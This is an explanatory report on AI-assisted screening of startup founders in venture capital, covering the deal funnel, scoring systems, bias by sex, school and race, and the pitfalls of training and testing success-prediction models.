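# Automated Screening of Startup Founders: Fairness and Accountability in Algorithmic Investment Decisions

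## What founder screening is and the terms for judging it

Founder screening is the first sorting of startups, in which people or software decide which founders an investor will examine closely. Most of it happens in venture capital firms. These firms raise funds from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, and use the money to buy shares in young private companies. General partners run the firm and choose the companies. The startup does not have to repay the money. The firm earns its return years later, when a larger company buys the startup or the startup's shares begin trading on a stock exchange. If the startup fails, the firm usually loses its investment.

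Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, cite two earlier studies in which more than half of venture investments lost money while a small share produced a large part of the returns. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, find the same skew in the records of Sapphire Capital Partners, a UK manager of early-stage funds. Of the 243 investments they count, ten hold half of the total value and 47 are worth nothing. Partners therefore look for the rare company that could pay for all the others, and they turn away many businesses that a bank would consider sound.

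Venture capitalists are short of time. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in late 2015 and early 2016. The average firm had 14 employees, five of them senior investors, and spent 118 hours investigating each deal. The median firm closed about four deals a year. Investors reject most startups. Martin Tobias, the founder of Incisive Ventures, turns down 99% of them, according to *Longtime investor Martin Tobias says no to 99% of startups* (Schlosser, 2026).

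Investors call the steps from finding a company to investing in it the deal funnel. It starts with sourcing, the search for candidates. In the survey, founders who contacted a firm without a connection accounted for only 10% of completed deals, while professional contacts, other investors and companies already in the portfolio supplied almost 60%. Screening comes next. For every deal that closed, the average firm had considered 101 companies, met the managers of 28 and discussed 10 among the partners. About five of those reached due diligence, in which the firm calls references, studies the market and compares competitors. The partners, sitting as an investment committee, then decide whether to offer a term sheet, a summary of the price and conditions. After the deal, most firms support the company by advising on strategy and introducing it to customers and later investors.

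A founder rejected by one firm may still raise money from another, provided the other firm judges differently. Jang and Kaplan studied a Chicago fund that considered 8,815 startups between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 of them in depth and funded 114. About 30% of the startups it considered went on to raise at least $1 million from venture investors, most of them without this fund's money.

### Where the software sits

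Venture firms have adopted AI much faster since 2022, and screening is the most common use, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital* (2025). The most detailed account of how they use it is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026). Between May and December 2025, the four Oxford researchers interviewed 30 partners, executives and data specialists, mostly in Europe and North America. They chose firms that already use AI substantially, so their findings describe early adopters and may not hold for the whole industry. They also relied on what interviewees said about their systems and did not test the systems themselves.

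The firms set up their sourcing systems in three ways. Some write their own software, which collects data from many sources and sends an alert when a company shows signs of growth. Many smaller and mid-sized firms subscribe to commercial databases such as Harmonic, PitchBook or Crunchbase and set filters for region, sector and stage. Others pay a specialist studio to design and run a platform. All three kinds of system use much the same signals: new company registrations, changes in shareholders, job postings, web traffic, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and product launches. Some firms also search university technology offices and scientific publications.

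A screening model is software that turns a founder's or applicant's data into a score, rank or recommendation, which is used to sort incoming companies. Most of the data-driven firms set an explicit threshold, and only companies above it go to a person. Firms choose what goes into the score. Some award founders points for seniority, an earlier company sale, a place in an accelerator (a short support programme for startups) or backing from well-regarded investors. One firm leaves out founder data because it finds them too noisy, and instead uses the track record of the startup's earlier investors. Some firms deliberately let more weak companies through to avoid losing unusual founders.

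One interviewee's firm cuts about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen this way. Another interviewee estimated that the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. Each figure comes from one person. Saïd Business School, announcing the study, reported that fewer startups now receive partner attention. In the older survey, roughly 10% of companies reached the partners, but that percentage isn't directly comparable with the newer estimate, because a system that scrapes company registers counts thousands of startups that nobody at the firm would have heard of ten years earlier.

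Firms do receive too many leads to read them all. Analysts at Sapphire took 44.7 minutes on average to assess an application by hand. At that pace, assessing 1,000 leads a week would take about 19 people working full time, which is more than the staff of the average firm in the survey.

People make the final decision at nearly all the firms in the Oxford study. Limited partners back general partners, not models, and expect someone to be accountable for the choice. Hellmann and colleagues found two exceptions. One firm has no investment committee and invests when several models agree, always on terms set by another investor. The other counts its model as a committee member alongside two partners, who take up a deal only if the model's signal is positive, so the model effectively has a veto. At the other firms, human judgement in the final decision helps only the founders who reach that stage.

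### One founder's path

Ines Duarte is an invented founder, a former hospital pharmacist who is building software to forecast drug shortages. The first half of her story follows the sourcing methods in the Oxford interviews, and the second follows the formula that Tang and Carson published for DealsFlow, the screening system Sapphire uses. Her ratings and the cut-off of 68 are also invented.

Duarte registers her company. Within days, a fund's scraper finds the registration and matches her name to a professional profile. It also collects her website, a pitch deck (the slides founders show investors) from a competition page, and a hospital newsletter that mentions a trial of her product. She has not applied to the fund and does not know it exists.

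A large language model, an AI system that processes and produces text, rates her startup from 0 to 100 in six categories: vision 72, market 84, financials 62, founders 55, traction 64 and differentiation 82. Ordinary code then takes a weighted average in which founders count double, vision counts once and the other four each count one and a half times. The result is 68.9, just enough to pass.

Two checks follow, and both can only lower a score. For an early-stage company, the code caps a factual category at 78 if no outside source backs it. Duarte's market and differentiation ratings rest on her own deck, so both fall to 78. Then a second call to the model looks for contradictions and may take up to 20 points off a category. Her deck gives her last job as head of medicines supply and her profile gives it as pharmacist, so her founder rating falls from 55 to 47. The final score is

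(1 × 72 + 1.5 × 78 + 1.5 × 62 + 2 × 47 + 1.5 × 64 + 1.5 × 78) / 9 = 65.4.

The software marks her as rejected, and nobody opens the deck. A founder rating of 59 would have put her through.

DealsFlow can automatically reject an application below a set threshold, but approval always requires a person. Tang and Carson warn that founders with a small public footprint could drop out "without a human reading their deck", and they recommend that funds sample and review automatic rejections. They did not test for differences between groups of founders. Sapphire sends a company to an analyst when only the deck supports its factual claims, but that safeguard would have missed Duarte because the newsletter supports her traction claims.

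A cut-off near 68 would also wrongly reject some companies and wrongly accept others. Tang and Carson scored 142 of Sapphire's older investments. A quarter of the companies worth between one and two times the money invested scored 67.5 or less, and a quarter of the total losses scored 70.3 or more. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, since its web searches could turn up news from after the investment.

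### The vocabulary

Lawyers and statisticians have words for what might be wrong with Duarte's rejection. The examples below come from her imaginary fund.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | People who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment | Women |
| Disparate treatment | Treating people differently because of a protected trait | The fund deducts five points from founders over 50 |
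| Disparate impact, or adverse impact | A neutral-looking practice that selects one group at a markedly lower rate | The fund requires a past job at a large technology company, and far fewer women than men pass |
| Proxy variable | A feature that is not a protected trait but is correlated with one, so that using it can reproduce a group difference | The year of a first degree gives away a founder's approximate age |
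| Selection rate | The share of a group's applicants who pass the screen | 40 of 200 men pass (20%), and 6 of 50 women (12%) |
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group | 12% / 20% = 0.6 |

A fund can avoid disparate treatment and still produce disparate impact, and courts have separate tests for these two kinds of discrimination. Some firms in the Oxford study suppress gender in their data, which stops a model from using it directly but not from using features correlated with it. Models that learn from past deals may also favour founders who resemble those that biased human investors backed.

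Three further terms describe how well a screen picks. The base rate is the share of all candidates who succeed. Precision is the share of picks that succeed, and recall is the share of all successes that are picked. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which language models argue for and against an investment, using 259 startups from the watchlists of five funds. A startup counted as a success if it had raised a Series A, the round that normally follows seed funding, or a later round by September 2025. Roughly 65 succeeded, so the base rate was 25%. The funds had invested in six of the startups, and two of those succeeded, so their precision was 33% and their recall was about 3% (two of roughly 65).

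That recall is very low, but a fund with money for six companies cannot back 65. Six picks are also too few to show that the investors beat the base rate. Recall matters much more at the screening stage, because reading one more weak deck takes an hour at most, while a good company rejected there may never come back. Bae and colleagues make a similar point and offer two ways of cutting the list. A fixed threshold passes everyone above a certain score, while a fixed quantity passes a set number, such as the top 20, so a founder's chances depend on who else applied that week.

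All three numbers also depend on the success label, the recorded outcome a model is trained to predict. In Jang and Kaplan's pool, the base rate is about 30% if success means raising $1 million and about 10% if it means raising $10 million.

### Why hiring and lending keep coming up

There is little research on screening models for founders, partly because suitable data are scarce. Bae and colleagues had to drop more than 90% of their original companies to get complete records with no information from after the investment decision. Sapphire's records cover only companies it funded, so they cannot show whether a rejected founder would have done well.

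Much of the evidence on automated screening comes from employers and lenders, whose task is similar. They have many candidates and a short file on each, and they try to predict how a person will turn out and set a cutoff. More data are available on their decisions, since researchers can send employers thousands of matched fictitious résumés and US mortgage lenders report applicants' race and sex to the government. The law is also more developed, because US courts have been judging hiring tests for discrimination since the 1970s, while venture capital is comparatively lightly regulated.

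The comparison with lending is weakest where success is very rare. Most borrowers repay, so a lender mainly tries to avoid the few who will not. A venture investor can tolerate many failures but not missing the one company that produces most of the fund's returns. A model that is good at spotting ordinary, solid outcomes may therefore suit a lender but work poorly for a venture investor. With so few large winners, it is also hard to check whether a score predicts success equally well for men and women.

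Founder screening differs from hiring and lending because the investor buys equity. A lender can respond to a doubtful application with a smaller loan or a higher rate, and an employer can compare applicants with a job description. An investor may work with a founder for years and has no agreed list of requirements to judge them against. Personal judgement therefore has a more legitimate place in investing, which makes bias harder to distinguish from it. Discrimination statutes that cover employment or credit may not apply to equity investments.

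At a fund that closes four deals a year, one more investment in a company led by a woman moves the women's share by 25 percentage points, so a year's investments are almost no evidence of whether the fund discriminates. But a screen that handles a thousand leads a week assesses about 50,000 a year, enough to compare selection rates much as one would for a large employer, if the fund knows which group each founder belongs to. It often will not, because founders whose data was scraped, such as Duarte, never filled in a form.

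## How investors choose founders without a model

Investors were choosing founders long before screening software existed, and a screening model is useful only if it improves on their choices. Those choices are hard to evaluate because researchers rarely see which startups a fund rejected or learn what became of them. A few studies have found ways around this problem.

### One fund's record

The Chicago fund that Jang and Kaplan studied kept unusually good records. Its staff analysed 366 startups in depth and scored each on team, market, product and exit (the prospects of a sale or a further round). Jang and Kaplan checked what had become of the startups by March 2024. The table leaves out startups that the fund rejected for being outside its home region, the American Midwest.

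| The fund's decision | Startups | Raised $1 million or more | Raised $10 million or more | Neither sold nor funded since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without scoring | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 56% |
| Scored, then rejected | 244 | 61% | 15% | 32% |
| Funded | 114 | 88% | 32% | 26% |

If success means raising $10 million, the base rate is about 8% and the fund's precision is 32%, so it picked about four times better than a random draw. Its recall was low, however. The percentages imply roughly 425 successes, of which the fund backed about 36. It rejected about 350 of the rest at the first sorting, before scoring them. Many of these were not realistic candidates, since staff turned startups down for being in the wrong industry, too early or too expensive. Staff gave the team as their main reason for fewer than 1% of rejections at this step, whereas the DealsFlow formula gives founders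 double weight there.

The team mattered more later on. The team score covered the number of founders, their skills, their experience in business, engineering and the industry, earlier startups, passion, and advisers. The gap between funded and rejected startups was largest on team, followed closely by product. When Jang and Kaplan controlled for industry, timing, earlier funding and how the fund had found the deal, a high team score predicted that a startup would raise $1 million, but not that it would survive or raise $10 million or more. Product scores did predict raising the larger sums. Jang and Kaplan conclude that the fund probably gave the team too much weight.

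That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Without controls, the team score's correlation with raising $10 million is almost the same as the product score's (0.148 against 0.152). With controls for industry and timing, the team score no longer significantly predicts which startups the fund chose, so it is hard to say how much weight the fund gave the team. Raising $10 million is also an imperfect measure of success. The fund's best reported deal was the sale, at almost 70 times the money invested, of a startup that had raised less than $1 million.

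Investors also vary widely in skill, so one fund is a poor guide to investors in general. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) traced the careers of about 37,000 US investment professionals. Only 38% of those with at least one investment ever got credit for a successful one, and the top 5% made about 90% of all net profits. A model that beats the typical investor may still do worse than the few who earn most of the money.

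### A test on 121,936 French companies

*Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) studies a whole market, including companies that no investor ever backed. Every four years, the French statistical office asks a sample of people who have just registered a company about their age, schooling, past jobs, motives, staff and customers. Lyonnet and Stern took 121,936 new companies from the 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010 surveys and used linked tax files to track their revenue.

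Lyonnet and Stern trained a gradient boosting algorithm, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They used 84,583 companies from the first three surveys to predict revenue at age five, based only on facts an investor could learn at a first look. Then they ranked the 37,353 companies from 2010, which they had kept out of the training. Venture investors had backed 120 of these, about 0.3%, so Lyonnet and Stern compared them with the algorithm's top 120. Counting closed companies as zero, the investors' picks averaged €283,000 in revenue at age five, and the algorithm's picks averaged €1.34 million. About 69% of the investors' picks were still operating, compared with 91% of the algorithm's.

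Investors make their money from exits (sales and stock-market listings), not from revenue. Lyonnet and Stern avoided exits as their main target because investors help to bring them about, so an algorithm trained on exits would favour the kind of companies investors already like. When they did train the algorithm on exits, its 120 picks produced ten, the same number as the investors' 120. The algorithm therefore did far better than investors on revenue but only matched them on exits, though the investors' own help may have caused some of their ten.

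Lyonnet and Stern estimated each investment's multiple, meaning its value per euro invested, from the company's revenue, typical sale prices in its industry and typical French deal terms. Dropping the half of the funded companies with the worst predictions would have raised the average multiple by 40%. Investing only in the 1% of all companies with the best predictions would have raised it by nearly 200%, or by 50% in a version limited to the industries and places investors already favoured. These figures are imputed because nobody knows what terms the unfunded companies would have accepted.

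### How investors weigh sex, school and Paris

Lyonnet and Stern then trained a separate model to predict which companies investors had backed. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.77, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen funded company above a randomly chosen unfunded one 77% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Using only the founder's sex, age and education, the model still reached 0.60. These three facts were much less useful for predicting which companies would do well, which suggests that investors rely on them too heavily.

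The study tested whether investors gave some founder traits too much weight. It used everything in the survey to predict each company's chance of an exit, then checked whether a trait still raised the chance of funding after allowing for that prediction. A trait that investors weighted properly would add nothing. Being male added 0.14 percentage points to a base of about 0.32%, so men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as their prospects justified. Paris founders were about twice as likely and graduates of elite schools (the *grandes écoles*) about three times as likely, although the estimate for elite schools rests on less data because the survey recorded them only from 2006. Investors also overweighted having founded a company before, but not age, nationality or having entrepreneurs in the family.

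All the traits investors overweight are associated with success. Psychologists and economists call this a "kernel of truth" stereotype, meaning that the difference between groups is real but people act as if it were larger. In the three earlier surveys, men founded 81% of the companies that reached the top 1% by revenue and 70% of the others, which makes a man nearly twice as likely as a woman to get there. In the 2010 survey, women were 28% of founders but only 9% of those with venture money, which makes a man about four times as likely as a woman to get funded. These raw ratios are further apart than the adjusted figure of 1.4 because they don't account for industry or anything else about the company.

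Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to memory. An investor meets a founder, thinks of past winners and judges whether the founder resembles them. Elite-school graduates were 2.2 times as common among the top 1% as among the rest, so they come to mind easily, even though most winners went to other schools. Lyonnet and Stern quote Paul Graham, who co-founded the accelerator Y Combinator: "I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg." Experience may not correct the mistake, because the favoured founders do succeed more often, and a model trained on past deals could repeat it.

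### Objections to the algorithms

An earlier American study reached a similar view. Diag Davenport, an economist then at Princeton, collected the venture deals of 16,054 startups that had been through leading accelerators and incubators between 2009 and 2016, and trained an algorithm to predict how they would turn out. In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), Davenport calls about half of the investments "predictably bad", meaning that their expected return was lower than investors could have had elsewhere. These investments cost 10 percentage points of return, or over $900 million on $9 billion. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) reports that founders' backgrounds, such as their school or board seats, were most strongly linked to the decision to invest when the startup was weak.

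Jang and Kaplan call both machine-learning papers suggestive but incomplete. Davenport took company data from PitchBook, which shows a firm as it is now, not as it was when the investor decided. If a founder's profile gained board seats or a better job after the company succeeded, the algorithm used information that no investor could have had. Davenport maintains that the predictions are based on information known at the time.

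Their objection to Lyonnet and Stern is that nobody knows which of the French companies investors ever considered. This affects the findings on both overweighting and missed winners. If elite-school graduates ask for venture money more often than other founders, they will get it more often, even if investors misjudge no one. Lyonnet and Stern narrowed the comparison to founders who said that finding finance was a main difficulty, and then to those who also matched the funded companies on industry and growth plans. The gap in revenue shrank but did not close. That makes it less likely that all the good unfunded companies were uninterested in venture money, but it doesn't show which companies applied.

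Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"*, doubts that investors want the kind of company the algorithm selected. Their pay gives them reason to prefer a 1% chance of a billion to a certain ten million. Nanda also finds that the French companies look mature, with more bank loans and better survival than American startups. The companies the algorithm picked fit that description. They started with 6.7 employees on average, against 2.3 for the funded companies, and 91% of their founders had stayed in an industry they already knew. Only 1% were in high technology, against 13% of the funded companies. Many of them may be sound businesses that a venture fund would be right to pass over. This is a strong objection to the 200% gain but a weaker one to the finding on sex, school and Paris, because Lyonnet and Stern judged those traits by exits, not revenue.

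France has a smaller and younger venture market than the United States, but investors in the two countries seem to fund fairly similar founders. Women were 9% of funded founders in France and 11.5% in the US, and about a quarter of funded founders in each country came from a handful of top schools.

### Experiments on sex and race

Company records can't show whether investors would respond the same way to two otherwise identical founders, so some researchers have tested this with fictitious ones. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) wrote pitches for 50 fictitious startups and sent 80,000 emails to 28,000 venture capitalists and angel investors (wealthy people who invest their own money) in the autumn of 2018. They varied only the sender's name. Emails from women received interested replies 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for men. The rate was 4.4%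 for senders with East Asian surnames and 4.1% for those with white surnames. The differences are small but statistically significant, and male investors also favored women. Gornall and Strebulaev stress that the results apply to unsolicited emails and not to anything that happens afterwards.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Michael Ewens and Richard Townsend studied AngelList, a website that matches startups with angel investors. According to Gornall and Strebulaev's summary, they found that startups led by women had more trouble than those led by men in attracting interest and money from male investors. The study's strength is that the companies were real, but the researchers could compare them only on characteristics they could observe. In a separate experiment, people who were not investors watched two pitch videos, one with a man's voice and one with a woman's, and 68% chose the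 pitch with the man's voice.

In *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, Zhang (2020) used two experiments to try to reconcile these results. In the first, US venture capitalists rated randomly generated startup profiles. They knew the profiles were invented, but rating them honestly would help a matching tool find real startups they might like. Zhang found no overall discrimination against women or Asian founders, but a gender gap appeared as investors tired. By the end of the session, they were 16.7% less likely to want to contact a startup led by a woman than a similar one led by a man, and they offered the woman-led startup 19.4% less money. The bias against women and Asian founders was concentrated among the most attractive startups.

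In the second experiment, Zhang emailed invented pitches to more than 17,000 venture capitalists, mostly in March and April 2020. Investors opened emails from women and Asian senders slightly more often, much as Gornall and Strebulaev had found. Founders with strong startups usually get an introduction to investors, so experiments with cold emails mostly measure how investors treat founders of struggling startups. Zhang concludes that the direction of the bias depends on the startup's quality.

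Economic theory suggests one possible reason for this. Suppose an investor assumes the average startup deserves 50 points out of 100, takes a man's file at face value and gives a woman's file only half as much weight. If both files merit 90, the man gets 90 and the woman gets 70, halfway to the average. If both merit 20, he gets 20 and she gets 35. The woman is therefore at a disadvantage when the investor is choosing among strong startups, but at an advantage among weak ones. Zhang's emails support this explanation for Asian founders, since adding information about quality narrowed the difference. Adding it did not narrow the difference for women. The preference for women was much larger at impact funds, which invest for social benefit as well as profit, so it looks more like a wish to support women.

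*Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup* (Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor, 2024) compared men and women who had founded the same company together, which held the quality of that company constant. The women were 28.1% less likely than their male co-founders to raise venture money for another startup. Among those who did raise money, women got 53.3% less than men after a failure and 24.6% less after a success.

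Women were also less likely to start another business, which explains part of the gap. Among founders who did, women were still 30% less likely to raise venture money after a failure and 18% less likely after a success. Their new startups reached an exit about as often as the men's, although only 588 founders had got far enough to compare. Co-founders can differ in skill or role, but comparing them is closer to a like-for-like test than most comparisons of real founders.

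Hebert and colleagues also found that startups with women founders received 14% less funding than others, and a further 7.8% less if another woman's company had recently failed in the same investor's portfolio. A past success with a woman founder did not lead to a matching increase. An investor who was simply learning from experience would have adjusted after successes as well as failures.

### How more replies can go with less money

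These findings are compatible because replying to a founder takes an investor a minute, while investing takes money and years of work. Investors can therefore mildly favor women at the start and favor men more strongly later. Cold emails also lead to few deals. The Chicago fund did an in-depth analysis of 13.5% of the startups referred by other investors, against 5.3% of those that came by cold email or through the fund's own contacts.

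Women's share of funding also depends on how many of them apply. If investors receive 10,000 pitches, 1,000 of them from women, and reply at the rates Gornall and Strebulaev found, they send 45 interested replies to women and 369 to men, so women get 11% of the replies. If investors then fund one in ten of the men they reply to, are 30% less likely to fund the women they reply to, and give each funded woman 25% less money, women end up with 8% of the deals and 6% of the money. The figures for these later steps are invented, but both gaps are in the range that Hebert and colleagues report. An audit of the replies alone would show a slight bias in favour of women.

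### Who gets the money

In 2025, US startups with at least one woman among their founders raised a record $73.6 billion, up from $44.7 billion two years earlier, and for the first time took more than a quarter of all venture money. Lazarus (2026) explains in *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion* that the record is misleading because two AI companies, Anthropic and Scale AI, raised more than $30 billion of it. Without them, the total would be lower than in 2023, and the share would be closer to a sixth than a quarter. The number of deals fell for the fourth year in a row.

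The definition also raises the figure, because a company with one woman among several founders counts in full. Anthropic, for example, counts because Daniela Amodei co-founded it. All-women teams received about 2% of the money in 2022, and in 2025 their funding and deal numbers fell more steeply than those of mixed teams. A fund can therefore report 25% or 2% for the same market, depending on which startups it counts. Counting funded founders instead of money reduces the effect of a few giant rounds. On that measure, Hebert and colleagues estimate that women were 13.3% of founders with venture backing between 2010 and 2022. Women were 16% of first-time founders but only 4% of those who had founded three or more venture-backed companies.

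The figures on race are older and count founders rather than dollars invested. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a 2017 study in which Asian Americans were 11% of venture-backed entrepreneurs, against 5% of the US labour force, and Black Americans less than 1%. They decided not to test Black founders in their own email experiment, partly because investors might not recognise the names as Black. Jackson is the most common majority-Black surname in the United States, but when they showed 100 people photographs of 34 funded founders called Jackson, the viewers identified only one as Black. Zhang also left Black founders out, so the email experiments provide no evidence on the group with the smallest share of funded founders.

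## What screening models learn and how well they predict success

Developers train a screening model on thousands of files from founders whose companies have already succeeded or failed. They mark the successes, and an algorithm finds which facts in the files correlate with success. The model's scores for new founders depend on whose files the developers could get and what they counted as success.

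### Training a model, step by step

Developers first collect profiles, usually from LinkedIn, where people describe their own careers, and from the database Crunchbase. Both sources are messy. To build *VCBench*, a public test of how well AI systems predict founders' success, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) merged 314 industry labels into 61 and deleted internships and short courses from the founders' profiles. They then dropped every founder with no job left on file, so someone who went straight from internships to starting a company would not appear in the data.

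Gaps in the databases can also produce wrong labels. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) matched 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products, to funding records in Crunchbase. About 80% of the launches with a working website had no Crunchbase record. These counted as failures, even if the company had raised money. Crunchbase covers American companies with institutional backers best, so this error probably affects foreign startups more often.

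The developers then choose a success label, and the base rate can vary widely with that choice. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, examined 34,902 American funding rounds. The startup eventually went public in 7% of them, was acquired in 38%, and raised money again in 53%. Acquisitions are hard to interpret because the buyer may want a thriving company or only what is left of a failed one.

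Next, the developers remove any information that nobody could have had when the investor had to decide. VCBench uses only what was on a founder's record before the company started. Other datasets include some later information. PHBench, for example, includes the number of followers that a product's makers have on the site, but Ihlamur and colleagues collected those numbers in 2026. The makers of a product launched in 2019 had therefore had about seven years to gain followers, perhaps because their company did well.

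The web searches in the DealsFlow test have the same problem. Among Sapphire's older investments, the system found outside evidence for 64% of the factual categories at companies that became worth more than twice the money invested, and for 38% at companies that Sapphire wrote off. Tang and Carson cannot tell whether the more successful companies already had more evidence when they applied or gained it later by succeeding. The language model they used, GPT-6 Luna, has a knowledge cut-off in May 2026, so its training data may also include what happened to some of these companies.

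In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) trained models on the 4,500 public VCBench profiles, of which 405 are successes. A model that rejected every founder would be right 91% of the time, so Ihlamur made each success count ten times as much as a failure in training. The final model consists of 227 decision trees. Each checks a single fact, such as whether the founder has sold a company before, and raises or lowers the score slightly. Trees that checked several facts in a row fitted the training profiles but gave unstable results on others, because 405 successes are too few to learn combinations from.

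The last step is to test the model on founders it has not seen, preferably from later years, because investors always apply a model to newer founders than those it learned from. Lyonnet and Stern did this by testing on companies from 2010. PHBench does not test on later years, because each of its subsets mixes launches from all years, but it does show why developers should leave the final test data alone until the end. Ihlamur and colleagues tried 144 versions of their models and kept the one with the highest F0.5 on a set with 53 successes. F0.5 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives precision twice the weight. The chosen version scored 0.284 on that set but only 0.097 on a hidden test set, because most of its apparent skill came from picking the luckiest of 144 attempts.

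### When the label is later funding

Many studies use a later funding round as the success label, since databases record rounds quickly and clearly. But a round is a decision by investors, so a model trained on it learns to predict what investors will do.

*Beyond Isolated Investor* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that predicts whether a startup will raise money again within a year of its first round. A language model simulates individual investors, each based on a real investor's career and past deals, and these simulated investors influence one another before they vote. The system draws them from the startup's existing backers and those backers' past co-investors, because 77% of the investors in new rounds came from that group. Simulating the group improved the ranking of the system's top ten picks by about 25%, and it helped most with startups at the centre of the investor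 network. Each simulated investor is also given the gender of the team members. The system may well be good at forecasting who gets money, but a fund that used it to choose founders would be copying other investors' contacts and preferences.

Suppose men and women each lead 1,000 startups, and 200 in each group are strong businesses. Investors fund 60% of the strong companies led by men and 45% of those led by women, so the data show 120 successes among the men and 90 among the women. A model that predicts this label perfectly will rate women a quarter lower on average, and checking it against the same label will reveal no error. These numbers are invented, but the gap is within the range that Hebert and colleagues found between male and female co-founders, whose later companies reached exits about equally often.

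The label also depends on market conditions. In PHBench, 1.29% of the products launched in 2020 led to a Series A within 18 months, but only 0.50% of those launched in 2022, after the funding boom had ended. A model trained on data from boom years will overestimate the chances of founders who launch in a slump.

Still, a seed fund has good reason to care about what later investors think. Its companies usually need more money to survive, and a company that others want to buy into is worth more. Bissoto finds a correlation of 0.77 between the money a startup raises and its valuation, among the roughly 4% of rounds with a known valuation. Later funding is a reasonable label for predicting whether a startup will find another investor, but a poor one for finding good founders whom investors overlook.

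Some studies count several different outcomes as success. Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024), in *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, used 20,172 Crunchbase profiles and counted a stock-market listing, an acquisition or a new funding round as success. Their model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 74.33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the startups' descriptions of themselves, it reached 72.00%. Because the success label combines these outcomes, the figures don't separate the model's ability to spot good businesses from its ability to spot fundable ones.

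### Founders nobody funded

A fund learns how its own investments turn out but usually learns nothing about the founders it rejected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be seen. Tang and Carson could therefore test whether DealsFlow ranks Sapphire's funded companies correctly, but not how many good founders it would have turned away.

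It did moderately well on that narrower task, with an AUC of 0.71 for telling write-offs from other investments. A simple statistical model that used only the sector, the stage and the size of the first cheque reached 0.64, and with 142 companies the difference could be due to chance. The size of the first cheque alone, a rough sign of how much the fund believed in the company, predicted write-offs no better than chance.

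The gap can affect new decisions. One part of DealsFlow, which Tang and Carson describe but did not evaluate, looks for past deals that resemble a new application. If it finds at least three that the fund backed, it can raise or lower the application's estimated chance of survival by as much as 35 percentage points, depending on how those deals turned out. It ignores rejected applications because nobody knows their outcomes. A founder unlike anyone the fund has backed gets no adjustment, even if similar founders have done well elsewhere.

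Investors also change the outcomes they measure. Ines Duarte, the invented founder whom the imaginary fund rejected, might have signed up ten hospitals with the fund's money and introductions. Instead she runs out of cash and closes, and the next version of the model is trained on her file to predict failure for founders like her. Bae and colleagues point out that no test on past data can measure how much an investor contributed to a startup's success, because nobody can observe the same startup without the investor.

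The resulting error can help or harm a group. If investors demand more of women before funding them, the funded women will be stronger than the funded men, and a model trained on their business results may overrate women. If investors then give those women less money and help, the model may underrate women instead.

Studies that also follow unfunded companies, such as those by Jang and Kaplan and by Lyonnet and Stern, solve part of the problem, but they show only how those companies did without the money. VCBench covers only founders whose companies raised at least $100,000, so it omits founders whom every investor refused. A fund could also back a few founders whom its model rejects to learn how they do, although that costs money.

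### Companies too young to judge

Startups take years to succeed or fail, so the most recent outcomes in any dataset are incomplete, or "censored" in statistical terms. Sapphire had written off none of the 73 companies it had backed in the previous two years, and it still valued 81% of them at exactly what it had paid. It had written off 30% of the 93 companies it had backed three to five years earlier.

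A model can exploit this without learning anything about startups. Tang and Carson found that, across the whole portfolio, the year of investment alone separated write-offs from other companies with an AUC of 0.72, slightly higher than their full system's AUC on older deals. They therefore judged the system only on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, where the year of investment no longer helped predict write-offs.

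Other researchers handle censoring differently. Bissoto dropped the last five years of data. Chen and colleagues counted a company as a failure if it had not taken off within eight years, but they concede that a startup founded in 2017 has had less time to prove itself than one founded in 2012. Ihlamur and colleagues kept their 2025 launches and estimate that fewer than 35 will prove mislabeled. They call that negligible among 67,292 launches, but the dataset has only 528 successes, so 35 more would be noticeable.

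Censoring can also distort comparisons between groups. If women or founders from a new region have entered the market mainly in recent years, their companies will be younger on average, and labeling every company that has not yet succeeded as a failure will misclassify more of them.

Some researchers predict early signs of success instead of waiting for final outcomes. *YC Bench* (2026) ranks startups in a Y Combinator batch by a score for early customers and public attention, which is available within months. In its first version, for the winter 2026 batch, only 11 startups had data on customers or sales, and the score's weights come from investors' rules of thumb. A count of Google mentions before the application deadline picked out many of the startups that later had the most traction. The score allows quick testing, but it may also reward founders who were already well known.

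### VCBench

Chen and colleagues built VCBench to compare AI systems on the same task. It contains 9,000 founders, most of whom started companies in the United States between 2010 and 2018, and 810 of them count as successes. A founder counts as a success if their latest company was worth more than $500 million when it was sold or listed, or if it raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as a failure if the company started with between $100,000 and $4 million and then had no sale, listing or substantial new funding within eight years. The success rate in VCBench is therefore 9%, compared with 1.9% in the real market, according to Chen and colleagues.

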